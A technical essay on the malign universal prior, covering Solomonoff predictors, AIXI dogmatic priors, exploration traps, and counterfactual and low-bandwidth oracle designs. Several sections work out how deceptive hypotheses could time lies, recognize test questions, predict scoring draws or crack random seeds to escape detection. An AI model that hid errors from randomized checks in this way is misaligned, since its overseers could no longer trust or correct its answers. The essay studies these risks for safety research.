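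Christiano replied that people must also find the inputs on which the system would go wrong. They can search for these beforehand, which is called adversarial training, or correct the system whenever it fails in use. The second approach works only if people survive the failures. Even someone who could judge every answer correctly could die the first time the system receives a dangerous input. Christiano thought it more realistic that many systems would receive such inputs at about the same time, causing a first wave of failures.

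The way a Solomonoff predictor updates its weights supports Christiano here. A practice question reduces the manipulators' lead only if they answer it falsely, and they have no reason to do so unless they think the question might be real.

The manipulators may well be able to tell which questions are tests. If the government already knows the answer to a question, its decision probably does not depend on the forecast. The government could ask about sites where geologists have worked out how water moved over the past 10,000 years, and withhold the findings until the predictor has answered. These questions resemble the real one, but they concern the past rather than the future, which may be enough for the manipulators to recognize them as tests.

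Practice questions would be a strong defence if manipulators couldn't tell them from real ones. If 99 of every 100 apparently decisive questions were practice, manipulators who lied about all of them would lose 990 bits for every real decision they influenced. The government would need many questions whose right answers it knows, and would have to make them look like questions whose answers it doesn't know.

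### Why Christiano doubts that this matters in practice

Christiano defended the argument but agreed with Wentworth that the malign universal prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. The manipulators succeed because they are much more capable than the person using the predictor, and Christiano thinks people should avoid that situation for other reasons.

Kosoy asked what those reasons were. Christiano answered that anyone building a predictor wants to be as intelligent as possible with the computing power available. If the predictor finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than its user, the user is wasting that power. Deleting the dangerous hypotheses would not fix this, because it would leave the user even less capable and further behind competitors.

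Kosoy objected that a predictor need not run the manipulators. It could reason about what such agents would probably do, much as a person can predict a chess player's move without reproducing the player's brain. This need not be wasteful. Christiano agreed that this would be less pathological but still thought it a poor way to learn about the world. In his view, a capable system should learn directly what those agents know, without having to think about what they would think.

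Kosoy then asked about a case in which the only good explanation for the exact value of some physical constant was that simulators like to simulate universes with that value. It would then seem rational to reason about the simulators. This weakens Christiano's reason for doubt, since a system could end up reasoning about manipulators without using its computing power badly. But the example assumes evidence that nobody has found.

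### An argument over a predictor that could run

In 2025, two commenters on Wyeth's post debated whether a limit on total error rules out manipulators in a predictor that a computer could in principle run. The first proposed a cut-off version of Solomonoff induction that gives equal weight to every program of some fixed length *N* and stops any that runs longer than a time *T*.

Shorter programs still get more weight in this version. A program that needs only *k* bits can be followed by any *N* − *k* unused bits, so it appears 2^(*N* − *k*) times among the 2^*N* programs of length *N*. Its total share is 2^(−*k*), as in ordinary Solomonoff induction. The usual limit on total error also holds, relative to any sufficiently short and fast program.

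The second commenter replied that the time limit would usually rule out simulating our own universe, which takes an enormous amount of computation. The predictor would have to find some other program that works, and this might be a more efficient learning method with assumptions and perhaps goals of its own. The first commenter doubted that the shortest program would contain a general learning method that then had to find and run the right predictor, since running that predictor directly should take less code. The second thought that even a moderately complex world could easily need a longer description than a learning method.

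The first commenter cited the limit on total error. The second replied that manipulators can stay well within that limit by choosing carefully when to be wrong, and offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the limit rules them out.

The second commenter is right that the limit permits well-timed lies, as the camera example showed, but this does not show that any program in the mixture would tell them. That depends on whether a program with goals is shorter than the honest one and can run within the time limit, and neither commenter had an estimate. The first commenter also warned that programs on a real computer might interfere with the hardware that runs them, while the limit assumes they can only output predictions.

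The second commenter also mentioned that the manipulators could lie about actions that the user is unlikely to take, which would not use up any of the permitted error.

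## An agent that never tests a predicted disaster

A lie about an unlikely action is even less likely to be exposed when the lie itself discourages people from taking that action. Suppose engineers ask a Solomonoff predictor whether opening a valve would flood a town. Opening it would be harmless, but the predictor assigns a high probability to a flood, so the engineers leave the valve shut. Because the prediction is never tested, the hypotheses that falsely predicted a flood keep their weight and will predict one again next year.

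People who heed a false prediction like this never collect the evidence against it, so the error goes uncorrected. The government choosing a site for nuclear waste got no feedback because the outcome was 10,000 years away. The engineers could check the prediction within the hour, but only by opening the valve.

False promises lack this protection. If manipulators claim that opening the valve will double the water supply, the engineers open it and see that it doesn't. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggested that threats may therefore stay credible for longer than incentives, since an agent that obeys a threat never sees whether it was real. Another replied that a promise can also succeed if the agent must do something irreversible to earn the reward, such as handing over all its power, because the agent then discovers the deception too late.

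### AIXI learns only about what it does

The clearest mathematical results on this problem concern AIXI, the idealized agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI repeatedly takes an action and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and predicts the observations and rewards that follow. AIXI weighs these programs much as a Solomonoff predictor does. It plans its actions to maximize expected future reward, averaged over all the hypotheses, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones.

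A policy specifies what to do after every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. AIXI learns how much reward its own policy brings, but its estimates for other policies may stay wrong because an agent receives no evidence about the results of actions it doesn't take, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that an unlucky choice of universal machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however foolish. This disproved an early conjecture, recalled by Meulemans and colleagues, that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment.

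### The dogmatic prior

Their construction starts with any computable policy, π, and an ordinary universal mixture, ξ, which is the weighted average of hypotheses that AIXI would normally use. They define a further environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. They then form a new mixture,

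ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Every hypothesis in ξ still has some weight in ξ′, so the new mixture is universal too. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior, because fear of hell makes AIXI conform to π as if to a dogma.

The theorem assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations. Expected future reward is a weighted average, so it also lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has followed π so far, and continuing to follow π has an expected reward above ε under ξ. Then the action π prescribes is the only optimal action under ξ′.

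The proof compares following π with departing from it. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so their relative weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Both predict the same reward for continuing to follow π, and by assumption this reward is greater than ε. Departing brings 0 if ν is right and at most 1 if ξ is right, so its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, and following π is always better.

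With ε = 0.1, for example, ν has about 91% of the weight, and AIXI expects a reward of at most 0.091 if it departs from π at all. It follows π as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so, even if another policy would reliably earn 0.9. If the reward it expects from π falls far enough, it has little to lose and may try another policy.

Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. If π gets only every third bit right, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI at that accuracy, although guessing at random would do better. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem. When π is about to guess wrongly, the next reward for obeying it is close to 0, so the threat of hell doesn't deter the agent from deviating.

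The same mistake is possible in the much simpler grid worlds of *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents. There, an agent can tell a trap from an empty square only by stepping onto it, and it can never leave a trap. If it starts out convinced that every neighbouring square is a trap, it might never move, even if the grid has no traps.

### What the theorem shows about manipulators

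The environment ν is a mathematical definition and has no aims. It has half the mixture's weight because Leike and Hutter chose the mixture that way, and they describe the universal machines behind such mixtures as unnatural. The theorem shows that a false prediction can control an agent's behavior indefinitely without losing weight. It gives no reason to think that simulated manipulators would have enough weight to do this, or that they would choose to.

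The bad mixture ξ′ still predicts almost as well as the ordinary mixture ξ. Since ξ has a weight of ε/2 in ξ′, the bound from the camera example limits the extra log loss of ξ′ to log₂(2/ε), or about 4.3 bits when ε = 0.1. But an agent that uses ξ′ could forgo most of the available reward forever. The argument that the choice of universal machine matters less as data accumulate therefore does not apply to agents.

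Leike and Hutter consider ruling out bad machines by requiring short translating programs, in both directions, between the chosen machine and a reference machine. They object that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. Their figures suggest that the requirement might also fail to rule out the dogmatic machine. Running the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes at most 4 extra bits when ε = 0.1. The length of the translation in the other direction depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, so both translations could be fairly short if the policy is as simple as "do nothing".

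An agent can stop testing its predictions even if its prior isn't dogmatic. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% chance to the change never coming. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile, because it raises the expected reward from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its estimate of the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another trial is then no longer worth the reward the agent would give up, so it would never notice if the change came at step 150.

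### How much weight a threat needs

Suppose an agent can choose between action A, which gives a reward of 0.5, and action B, which gives 0.9. The correct hypothesis predicts both rewards. A rival hypothesis makes the same prediction for A but predicts a reward of 0 for B. If the rival has a share *w* of the total weight, the agent expects 0.9(1 − *w*) from B, which is less than 0.5 when *w* is above 4/9, or about 44%.

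At 43% the agent still tries B and receives 0.9. If the rival had ruled out that result, it loses all its weight. At 45% the agent chooses A, and the rival loses no weight however many times the agent faces the same choice. Manipulators therefore need to know whether such a threat will work before making it, since they lose as much from a failed threat as from any other exposed lie.

If the rival instead predicts that B brings a loss of *L*, the agent expects 0.9(1 − *w*) − *Lw* from B. It avoids B if *w* is greater than 0.4/(0.9 + *L*).

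| Rival's prediction for B | Share of the weight needed to deter the agent | Rival's position relative to the honest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 0.3 bits behind |
| −1 | 21% | 1.9 bits behind |
| −100 | 0.4% | 8 bits behind |
| −1,000,000 | 0.00004% | 21 bits behind |

In the camera example, manipulators who were 20 bits behind could move a forecast by only about one part in a million, and the same limit applies here. In the last row, the agent assigns the disaster a probability of only four in ten million, but the predicted loss is so large that the expected loss still exceeds the 0.4 that the agent would gain from B.

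Manipulators can also steer an agent towards one action out of many without needing more weight for each alternative. In the dogmatic prior, a single hypothesis predicts hell after every departure from π. A rival group that threatens the agent for obeying π is at a disadvantage because the agent does obey. Any punishment the group predicts for the near future fails to arrive, so its hypothesis loses weight.

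### What limits on reward achieve

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, manipulators can't threaten a reward below 0. An agent then avoids B only if B's advantage over A is smaller than the manipulators' share of the weight. With 1% of the weight, they can make the agent give up at most 0.01 of reward in a single choice, which is still enough to tip a close decision, as with the grain store.

This protection depends on what the numbers between 0 and 1 stand for. Suppose the designer takes rewards that range from −100 to 1 and rescales them to the new range by adding 100 and dividing by 101. Action A now has a reward of about 0.995, B has about 0.999, and the predicted disaster has 0. The manipulators still need only 0.4% of the weight, because the ordinary rewards are so close together at the top of the range.

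The limit helps only if it removes the extreme losses, for instance by counting every outcome below 0 as 0. The agent then underestimates real disasters. If B really had a 5% chance of a loss of 100 and otherwise paid 0.9, an agent that counted the loss as 0 would expect 0.855 and choose B, although the true average is about −4.1.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) also proposes using an agent's aversion to large losses to make it safer. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses allow rewards as low as −*L*. If it assigns a probability *P* to receiving −*L* forever, its expected reward is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*P*. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected reward falls to −1 or below, which must happen once *P* reaches 2/(*L* + 1), or about 2% for *L* = 100.

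This agent doesn't need an unusual universal machine, because any universal prior gives some weight to programs in which disaster follows the first occurrence of a simple event. Nothing that happens before the event can refute those programs. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if *L* is large enough, the agent will never bring about a given event with a short description unless a mentor has already done so. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the *L* that the proof requires.

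The agent fears good novelties as much as bad ones, and Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that this prevents it from taking some harmless actions. Their result supports the idea that agents can avoid an action indefinitely because of a predicted disaster that never happens. But the agent fears anything simple and new, so manipulators would have to direct that fear at the particular actions they wanted the agent to avoid.

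### Trying the action anyway

A natural remedy is to make the agent explore by sometimes taking actions that don't look best. One method is Thompson sampling. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that the expected gap between this agent's performance and the best possible performance from its current position shrinks to zero. The proof covers any countable set of environments that includes the true one.

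In the example with actions A and B, suppose the rival has 45% of the weight and the honest hypothesis has the rest. On each draw, the agent has a 55% chance of drawing the honest hypothesis, in which case it tries B and discovers that the threat was false. If the manipulators have a 20-bit lead, the agent still draws the honest hypothesis eventually, after about a million draws on average. The size of the threatened loss makes no difference, because the draws depend only on the weights.

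That indifference to the size of a loss is dangerous when the threat is real. Suppose B would destroy the agent, but a mistaken hypothesis with 0.1% of the weight predicts that B gives a reward of 0.9. The agent tries B in about one round in 1,000, so it has a 63% chance of being destroyed within 1,000 rounds. Nothing refutes the mistaken hypothesis before the agent tries B, and if the agent keeps drawing hypotheses, it will eventually do so.

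The convergence theorem still holds for such an agent because it compares the agent's performance with the best possible from its current position, and in an inescapable trap every action is equally bad. Leike and colleagues point out that this guarantee gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and that an agent with the guarantee has to explore every trap in case it contains something valuable. They can limit the total reward lost through exploration only by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

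Cohen and colleagues show that this problem isn't specific to Thompson sampling. They consider any agent that is certain to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment, and they assume that the true environment never offers nearly perfect rewards forever. Suppose the agent tries some computable plan a hundred times and then never again, although it keeps having the opportunity. Another computable environment would match everything the agent has seen but give perfect rewards forever after the hundred-and-first attempt. The agent would never make that attempt, so it would fall short of the best possible performance in that environment, contradicting its guarantee. It must therefore keep trying every such plan.

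This argument replaces the hell of the dogmatic prior with a heaven that the agent can't rule out. Cohen and colleagues conclude that any event, including the agent's own destruction, will eventually either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

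Exploration can therefore expose a false threat when the agent would survive a mistake. If the engineers could contain a flood, they could open the valve at a random moment. If a flood would destroy the town, they would need other evidence that the valve was safe. Opening it slightly might not be enough, since manipulators could answer that test honestly, as with the dye at the waste site.

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. Their agent, Mentee, sometimes lets the mentor choose an action and learns from the result. It hands over control less and less often, and its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. If the mentor is an engineer who knows that the valve is harmless and opens it, the false prediction of a flood loses its weight. But the mentor may not know that the valve is safe, or may believe the same false prediction.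 The valve then stays shut, and the manipulators' prediction keeps its weight.

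## An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

The false warning about the valve goes undetected because nobody tests it. Other predictions pass a test only because people's reactions make them come true. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. An AI system rewarded for accuracy could learn to make such forecasts, since announcing them helps cause the outcome.

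An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs meant to be safe however intelligent the oracle is. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and that it would then get the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads.

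### Erasing a few answers and scoring only those

A user asks about some measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next year. The oracle gives an answer, *o*, and a random draw then determines what happens to it. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer. Occasionally the draw erases the answer, so that nobody ever sees it. An automated system then waits until it can measure *F*, and scores the answer. The reward is

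R = I_E · S(*F*, *o*),

where I_E is 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the best expected score by giving the true expected value of *F*. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)². If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 scores −4 either way, while an answer of 8 scores 0 or −16, which averages −8.

The oracle is scored only when its answer is erased, so its best answer is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. In that case *F* doesn't depend on *o*, so the oracle gains nothing from a self-fulfilling forecast.

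Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true after people read it. The network learned only from erased answers. Its error fell to zero on those but not on the answers people read, because it was predicting profits in a world where nobody had read the forecasts.

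The design works only for questions that the automated system can score. If the user asks whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to try the treatment whenever the draw erases the answer. The design can also fail if the user asks a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

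### Why manipulators would still lie

An oracle that pursues its reward has no reason to mislead its readers, because once they read its answer, its reward is zero whatever they do. Simulated manipulators still have a reason to mislead, because they want to influence the readers and value a high score only if it preserves their weight for later.

A Solomonoff predictor doesn't pursue a reward, but it can still answer counterfactually. Armstrong (2019) explains in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that a sequence predictor needs no reward function to forecast what it would observe next if the draw erased its answer. If it receives the truth only after an erasure, its hypotheses gain or lose weight only on the erased answers. A hypothesis therefore loses no weight for a lie that influences someone who reads it.

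*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the design in machine learning terms. Supervised learning trains a system on questions with known answers, and an erasure means that the current question has become one of them. The known answer must come from a source the oracle can't influence, and learning never stops, so the oracle can adjust as the questions change. Dai quotes Christiano on the benefit of choosing the training questions at random after the system has answered. If the system can't predict the choice, the questions it trains on can't noticeably differ from the ones people use, so a system that behaves well in training must also behave well in use.

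This reasoning is sound for common kinds of question. But a decisive query may come up only once, and with a 1% chance of erasure it will probably never enter the training data. A hypothesis that gives a false answer only to that query can therefore have a perfect training record. Dai lists simulators among the problems the design leaves unsolved. The oracle might conclude that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will change the training signal at a certain moment. It would then forecast the changed signal, and would give the same false answer even if it were in the real world.

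In a comment on the post, Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the score comes from a physical device, which a capable oracle might hack. The hypotheses of an idealized predictor can't do this because they can only output predictions, so the objection applies mainly to systems that people could build.

### The average price of an unscored lie

The manipulators take a risk because they must commit to an answer before the draw. Suppose they would lose 20 bits of weight if the system scored a lie, and the system scores 1% of answers. They then lose an average of 0.2 bits per lie. If they tell 100 such lies, the chance that none is scored is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

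| Share of answers that the system erases and scores | Average cost of a 20-bit lie | Chance that 100 lies all escape scoring | Average number of lies people read before the system scores one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 bits | 90% | 999 |
| 1% | 0.2 bits | 37% | 99 |
| 10% | 2 bits | 0.003% | 9 |
| 50% | 10 bits | less than 1 in 10^30 | 1 |

In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano does the same calculation for mistakes of any kind. If a learner gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions, each mistake that the usual guarantees count corresponds to 99 bad decisions without feedback and a final one with it. A guarantee of at most ten mistakes therefore allows about 1,000 bad decisions. If the learner stops learning when people start to use it, the guarantee doesn't cover its behavior in use.

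The limit on total log loss changes in the same way. If the honest hypothesis trails the manipulators by 20 bits, the predictor's excess loss on the scored answers is at most about 20 bits. Since the draw is independent of the answers, the scored ones contain on average 1% of the total excess loss, so the expected total over all answers can be as high as 2,000 bits. Saying 60% where 50% is right adds only about 0.0003 bits to the scored loss on average, so manipulators could do it about 68,000 times before they used up a 20-bit lead.

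The average loss matters little for a single decision. Manipulators with a large lead who lie about the northern waste site have a 99% chance of misleading the government and losing nothing. In the remaining 1% of cases, they lose 20 bits and mislead nobody. If a camera always recorded the truth, they would lose the full 20 bits, but only after the government had acted.

Random scoring therefore works best when people make many similar decisions and can recover from each bad one. A government that forecasts the water level in its wells would eventually catch the liars, after being misled perhaps a hundred times. Christiano prefers to build systems that can survive a few errors at the worst possible times.

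### If the manipulators can foresee the draw

All these figures apply to manipulators who know only the probability of an erasure. If they can predict the draw itself, they tell the truth whenever the system will score the answer and lie whenever people will read it. Their record on scored answers then stays perfect, however many lies they tell.

Even an inexact forecast of the draw helps them. If they can tell that today's chance of an erasure is 0.1% rather than 1%, the expected penalty for a 20-bit lie falls from 0.2 bits to 0.02.

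Ordinary computer-generated random numbers would give little protection against the hypotheses in a Solomonoff predictor. A computer produces them by applying a fixed procedure to a secret starting value, or seed. A real attacker could not feasibly try every 128-bit seed, but a Solomonoff predictor does not penalize hypotheses for running time. Simulated manipulators inside a hypothesis could therefore compare every seed's output with the record of past erasures. At a 1% chance of erasure, each draw reveals about 0.08 bits of information, so about 1,600 past draws could be enough to identify the seed and predict every later draw. The user would do better with a physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay. A program could match those draws only by containing the results or by guessing them, and either would reduce its weight.

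The question can also reveal the result of the draw. A sequence predictor might find a mark in its data saying that its answer has been erased. If the mark appears only when this is true, manipulators can use it to decide when to be honest, so the user has to put the same mark before every question, including those whose answers people will read. Preparations for scoring can reveal the result too. The government can avoid this by installing sensors at the waste site only after an erasure, when it is too late for the manipulators to use the information. If it must install them before asking, it has to do so for every question.

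People who run separate oracles also have to coordinate their erasures. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that if several people run counterfactual oracles with independent draws, erasing one oracle's answer doesn't erase the others'. Suppose two banks each use an oracle to forecast the same share price, and each answer has a 1% chance of being erased. When the first bank's answer is erased, traders still read the second bank's answer 99% of the time. The first oracle can then learn to predict a price that depends on the second oracle's forecast, which brings back the problem of self-fulfilling answers. Using a single draw for all the oracles would prevent this.

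### Scoring important questions more often

A user can raise the chance of erasure for the most important questions without losing many more answers overall. Suppose a user has 1,000 questions, one of them decisive, and is willing to lose about ten answers. If the user erases and scores each answer with a probability of 1%, a lie about the decisive question that would lower the oracle's score by 20 bits if scored lowers it by 0.2 bits on average. If the user instead uses a probability of 50% for the decisive question and 0.95% for the others, the expected loss is still about ten answers, but the lie lowers the score by 10 bits on average.

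However, the user now has only a 50% chance of reading the answer that matters most. If the manipulators care only about that answer, the threat of losing weight doesn't deter them, and they lie anyway. A 90% chance of erasure would cut both their chance of success and the user's chance of getting any answer to 10%. Scoring important questions frequently is more useful when there are many of them. With a 50% chance of erasure, manipulators who always lie mislead the user once, on average, before the system scores them.

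The user must also know which questions are important. Christiano gives an example in which random checks almost always miss the crucial question. A learner says whether the number of primes from 1 to 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, the user asks the same question about each half of the range and sees whether the three answers are consistent. The user then picks one half at random and repeats the process until only one number remains, then checks by hand whether it is prime. If the learner's only error is to think that 1 is prime, all its answers are consistent with each other, but its answer for the full range is wrong. Each run of this process has a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching the number 1. Christiano concludes that the user needs some way to focus on the cases most likely to be surprising.

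If the manipulators can see how often the user scores each question, they can also infer from a high rate which question is decisive. And scoring still requires someone to find out the truth. The engineers would have to open the valve after every erasure, so scoring more often means running the possibly disastrous experiment more often. If the question is about groundwater 10,000 years from now, nobody can score the answer, so the draw makes no difference.

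### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits what an answer can contain. The user lists the permitted answers and checks that none of them could lead to the oracle's escape, or estimates the length of the shortest dangerous message and permits only shorter ones. In the extreme case, the oracle can only answer yes or no.

People read every answer, and the reward depends on what happens afterwards. For example, the oracle might be asked to pick, from a list of companies, the one whose shares will do best over the next week. The reward is (|L| − *r*)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and *r* is the chosen company's rank, so the best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. If the answer is advice, the user may need something to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that someone choosing research projects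 could fund both the oracle's choice and a random one, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out than the random one.

How much a fixed list of answers limits the harm from a lie depends on the question. If a user who asks which program to run next has reviewed 32 programs and accepts only a number from 1 to 32, manipulators can't supply their own program and can at most cause the user to run the worst of the 32. But the waste question has a yes-or-no answer, and one false answer puts the waste in the wrong place. Even if no answer on the list can help an oracle escape, one of them may still lead to a disastrous decision.

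A short list doesn't rule out self-fulfilling answers either, as Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge. They consider the worst questions to be those where giving an answer makes an unlikely outcome likely, and they recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not people hear it. Manipulators who give a false answer that events will expose lose the full 20 bits with a low-bandwidth oracle, but only 0.2 bits on average with a counterfactual oracle that is scored on 1% of its answers. If they forecast a bank failure and the forecast causes it, they lose nothing with the low-bandwidth oracle, since the forecast turns out to be correct. With the counterfactual oracle, the same forecast would be scored against a world in which depositors never heard it.

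Several short answers can also add up to a long one. If 5 bits is the longest message the user considers safe, the list can contain 32 answers. Asking two oracles for 5 bits each would cover 1,024 answers, but the two halves might combine into a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise the user to check and reward each part before asking for the next, and to make the oracle's reward depend on one answer at a time, so that it has no reason to plan across several. Simulated manipulators would still have a reason to do so, because their aims lie outside the reward and the same hypothesis remains available to answer the next question. Checking each part still helps, because a false part lowers that hypothesis's weight before they can send the rest.

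### Asking about an erasure that never happens

Some later proposals ask the same counterfactual question without actually erasing anything. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures occur only in an imagined world that the system uses to work out its answer. The user loses no real answers, but the answers are never scored against what happens after a real erasure. Manipulators could say anything about the imagined world, as long as they predicted everything the system does observe.

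*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking an AI for the probability of a future event on the assumption that its output is immediately deleted. The paper warns that if this assumption contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. A second copy of the AI would therefore judge whether revealing the answer might cause harm. If the AI were a Solomonoff predictor, the second copy would contain the same manipulators with the same weight, and they could report that revealing their false answer would be harmless.

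Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the question itself. Once someone has read the answer, the assumption that nobody read it is false, so the answer describes the wrong world. The forecast of 6 for a company that went on to earn 7.8 is a small example. But several answers may come true if people read them, and an oracle that chooses among them is influencing events. Heitzig's solution is to report a set of answers, C, chosen by a fixed rule. It is the smallest set for which

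C = { *f*(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where *f*(C′) is the outcome the oracle expects if it reports C′. However people narrow the set down, the outcome stays within it, and every value in it results from some way of narrowing it. If the oracle must report a range, and investors respond to a range as they would to some number in it, the answer for this company would be 6 to 10.5. The lower end is the profit without a forecast, and the upper end is the forecast that makes itself true.

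This rule leaves the oracle no choice between self-fulfilling answers, but it doesn't help against manipulators, because Heitzig takes the estimates *f* as given. Manipulators with most of the weight could falsify those estimates, and the rule would then produce a false range.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) avoid rewarding a predictor for influence by training it on fixed data, so the effects of its released answers never feed back into training. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. Few predictors would do this by chance, and nothing in the training rewards it.

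The proof covers harms that require many coordinated errors, but simulated manipulators may need only one error. It also measures errors against the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data. If manipulators hold most of the posterior weight, those probabilities already include their lie, and a predictor trained to match the posterior would repeat it. Whether this could happen depends on the prior. Bengio and colleagues use a prior over the truth of statements in natural language, which does not necessarily give manipulators the advantages they might have in a mixture of all programs.

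## A person who thinks for a year in a sealed room

Manipulators who plan to lie only once have to know when to do it. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017), AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor described a case where the right moment might be easy to recognise.

Some people seal a colleague in a room for a year to think about a problem and write down an answer at the end. They don't want to wait, so they give a predictor a long sensor recording and ask how it continues. The recording makes it possible to infer that the next bits will be whatever the colleague writes. When the year ends, they feed the real text to the predictor. Taylor thought this was probably not the best way to use a predictor, but a good way to show what can go wrong.

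Suppose the problem is how to stop an epidemic. The others read the forecast today and act on it tomorrow, a year before their colleague's real answer could expose a lie in it. If they are satisfied with the forecast and let their colleague out early, the real answer never arrives. The query is then counterfactual, because it asks what the colleague would have written after a year of thought that never took place.

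As with a false picture in the camera example, the manipulators can lie about the text and lose at most 10 bits. They put 1/1,024 of their probability on the honest forecast and the rest on a message of their own.

Weak manipulators can also exploit a long text in a way that they can't exploit a yes-or-no question. A year of thought could end in a vast number of different texts, and the honest hypothesis may give none of them a probability above 2^(−1,000). If the manipulators have only a millionth of the total weight, their message still has a probability of about one in a million, which is far higher. Users who read the single most probable text would therefore read the manipulators' message. They would be much safer drawing a text at random according to the predictor's probabilities, since they would then get the message only about once in a million draws.

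### How few false alarms the manipulators can afford

Suppose the same predictor also answers a million ordinary queries before the decisive one and gets feedback on all of them. The manipulators start 20 bits ahead and lose 10 bits each time they mistake an ordinary query for the decisive one and lie about it. Two such false alarms use up their lead, so their false-alarm rate must stay below about two in a million.

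Even at that rate, the manipulators need some luck, because they must have raised no more than one false alarm to still be ahead when the decisive query arrives.

| Average number of false alarms in a million ordinary queries | Average cost | Chance of still being ahead at the decisive query |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 bit | 99.5% |
| 1 | 10 bits | 74% |
| 2 | 20 bits | 41% |
| 10 | 100 bits | 0.05% |

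To recognize the decisive query reliably, the manipulators need clues that appear with it but with hardly any others. If a clue always appears with the decisive query but with only two in a million ordinary ones, seeing it multiplies the odds that this is the decisive query by 500,000. That is about 19 bits of evidence, since each bit doubles the odds. These bits measure how well the clue distinguishes one query from another, and they don't add to anyone's posterior weight.

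Nineteen bits is less than it sounds, because ten independent clues would be enough if each always accompanied the decisive query but only one in four ordinary queries. About one ordinary query in a million would have all ten.

The ordinary queries also filter out groups of manipulators that raise false alarms, since those groups lose weight while cautious ones keep theirs. If only one group in 1,024 is cautious enough, the cautious groups together start 10 bits below the combined weight of all groups, but they lose almost no more weight over a million ordinary queries. Manipulators who wait for overwhelming evidence, however, may fail to act on the decisive query.

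### Searching for the people who use predictors

In Christiano's account, the manipulators start with the decisions that matter and work back to the data. They study how civilizations arise in many possible worlds, look for people who use the universal prior to make decisions, and select the data streams that those people supply before important decisions. They then send these streams through their output rule, up to the point where a false continuation would help them. This is the anthropic update from the camera example, and it gives them a list of decisive queries in advance.

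Taylor points out that the agents inside a hypothesis can make this update, but the Solomonoff predictor can't make it on its own. The universal prior doesn't imply that anyone will use the data for a prediction. As Wyeth explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust.

Xu's guesses in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, used in the camera example to compare weights, can also show how much such a search would narrow the possibilities.

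| What the manipulators look for | Xu's guess | Equivalent in bits | Does it separate one user's queries from each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision important enough to influence | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
| A universal machine that gives their universe a short description | 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | 20 to 30 | No |
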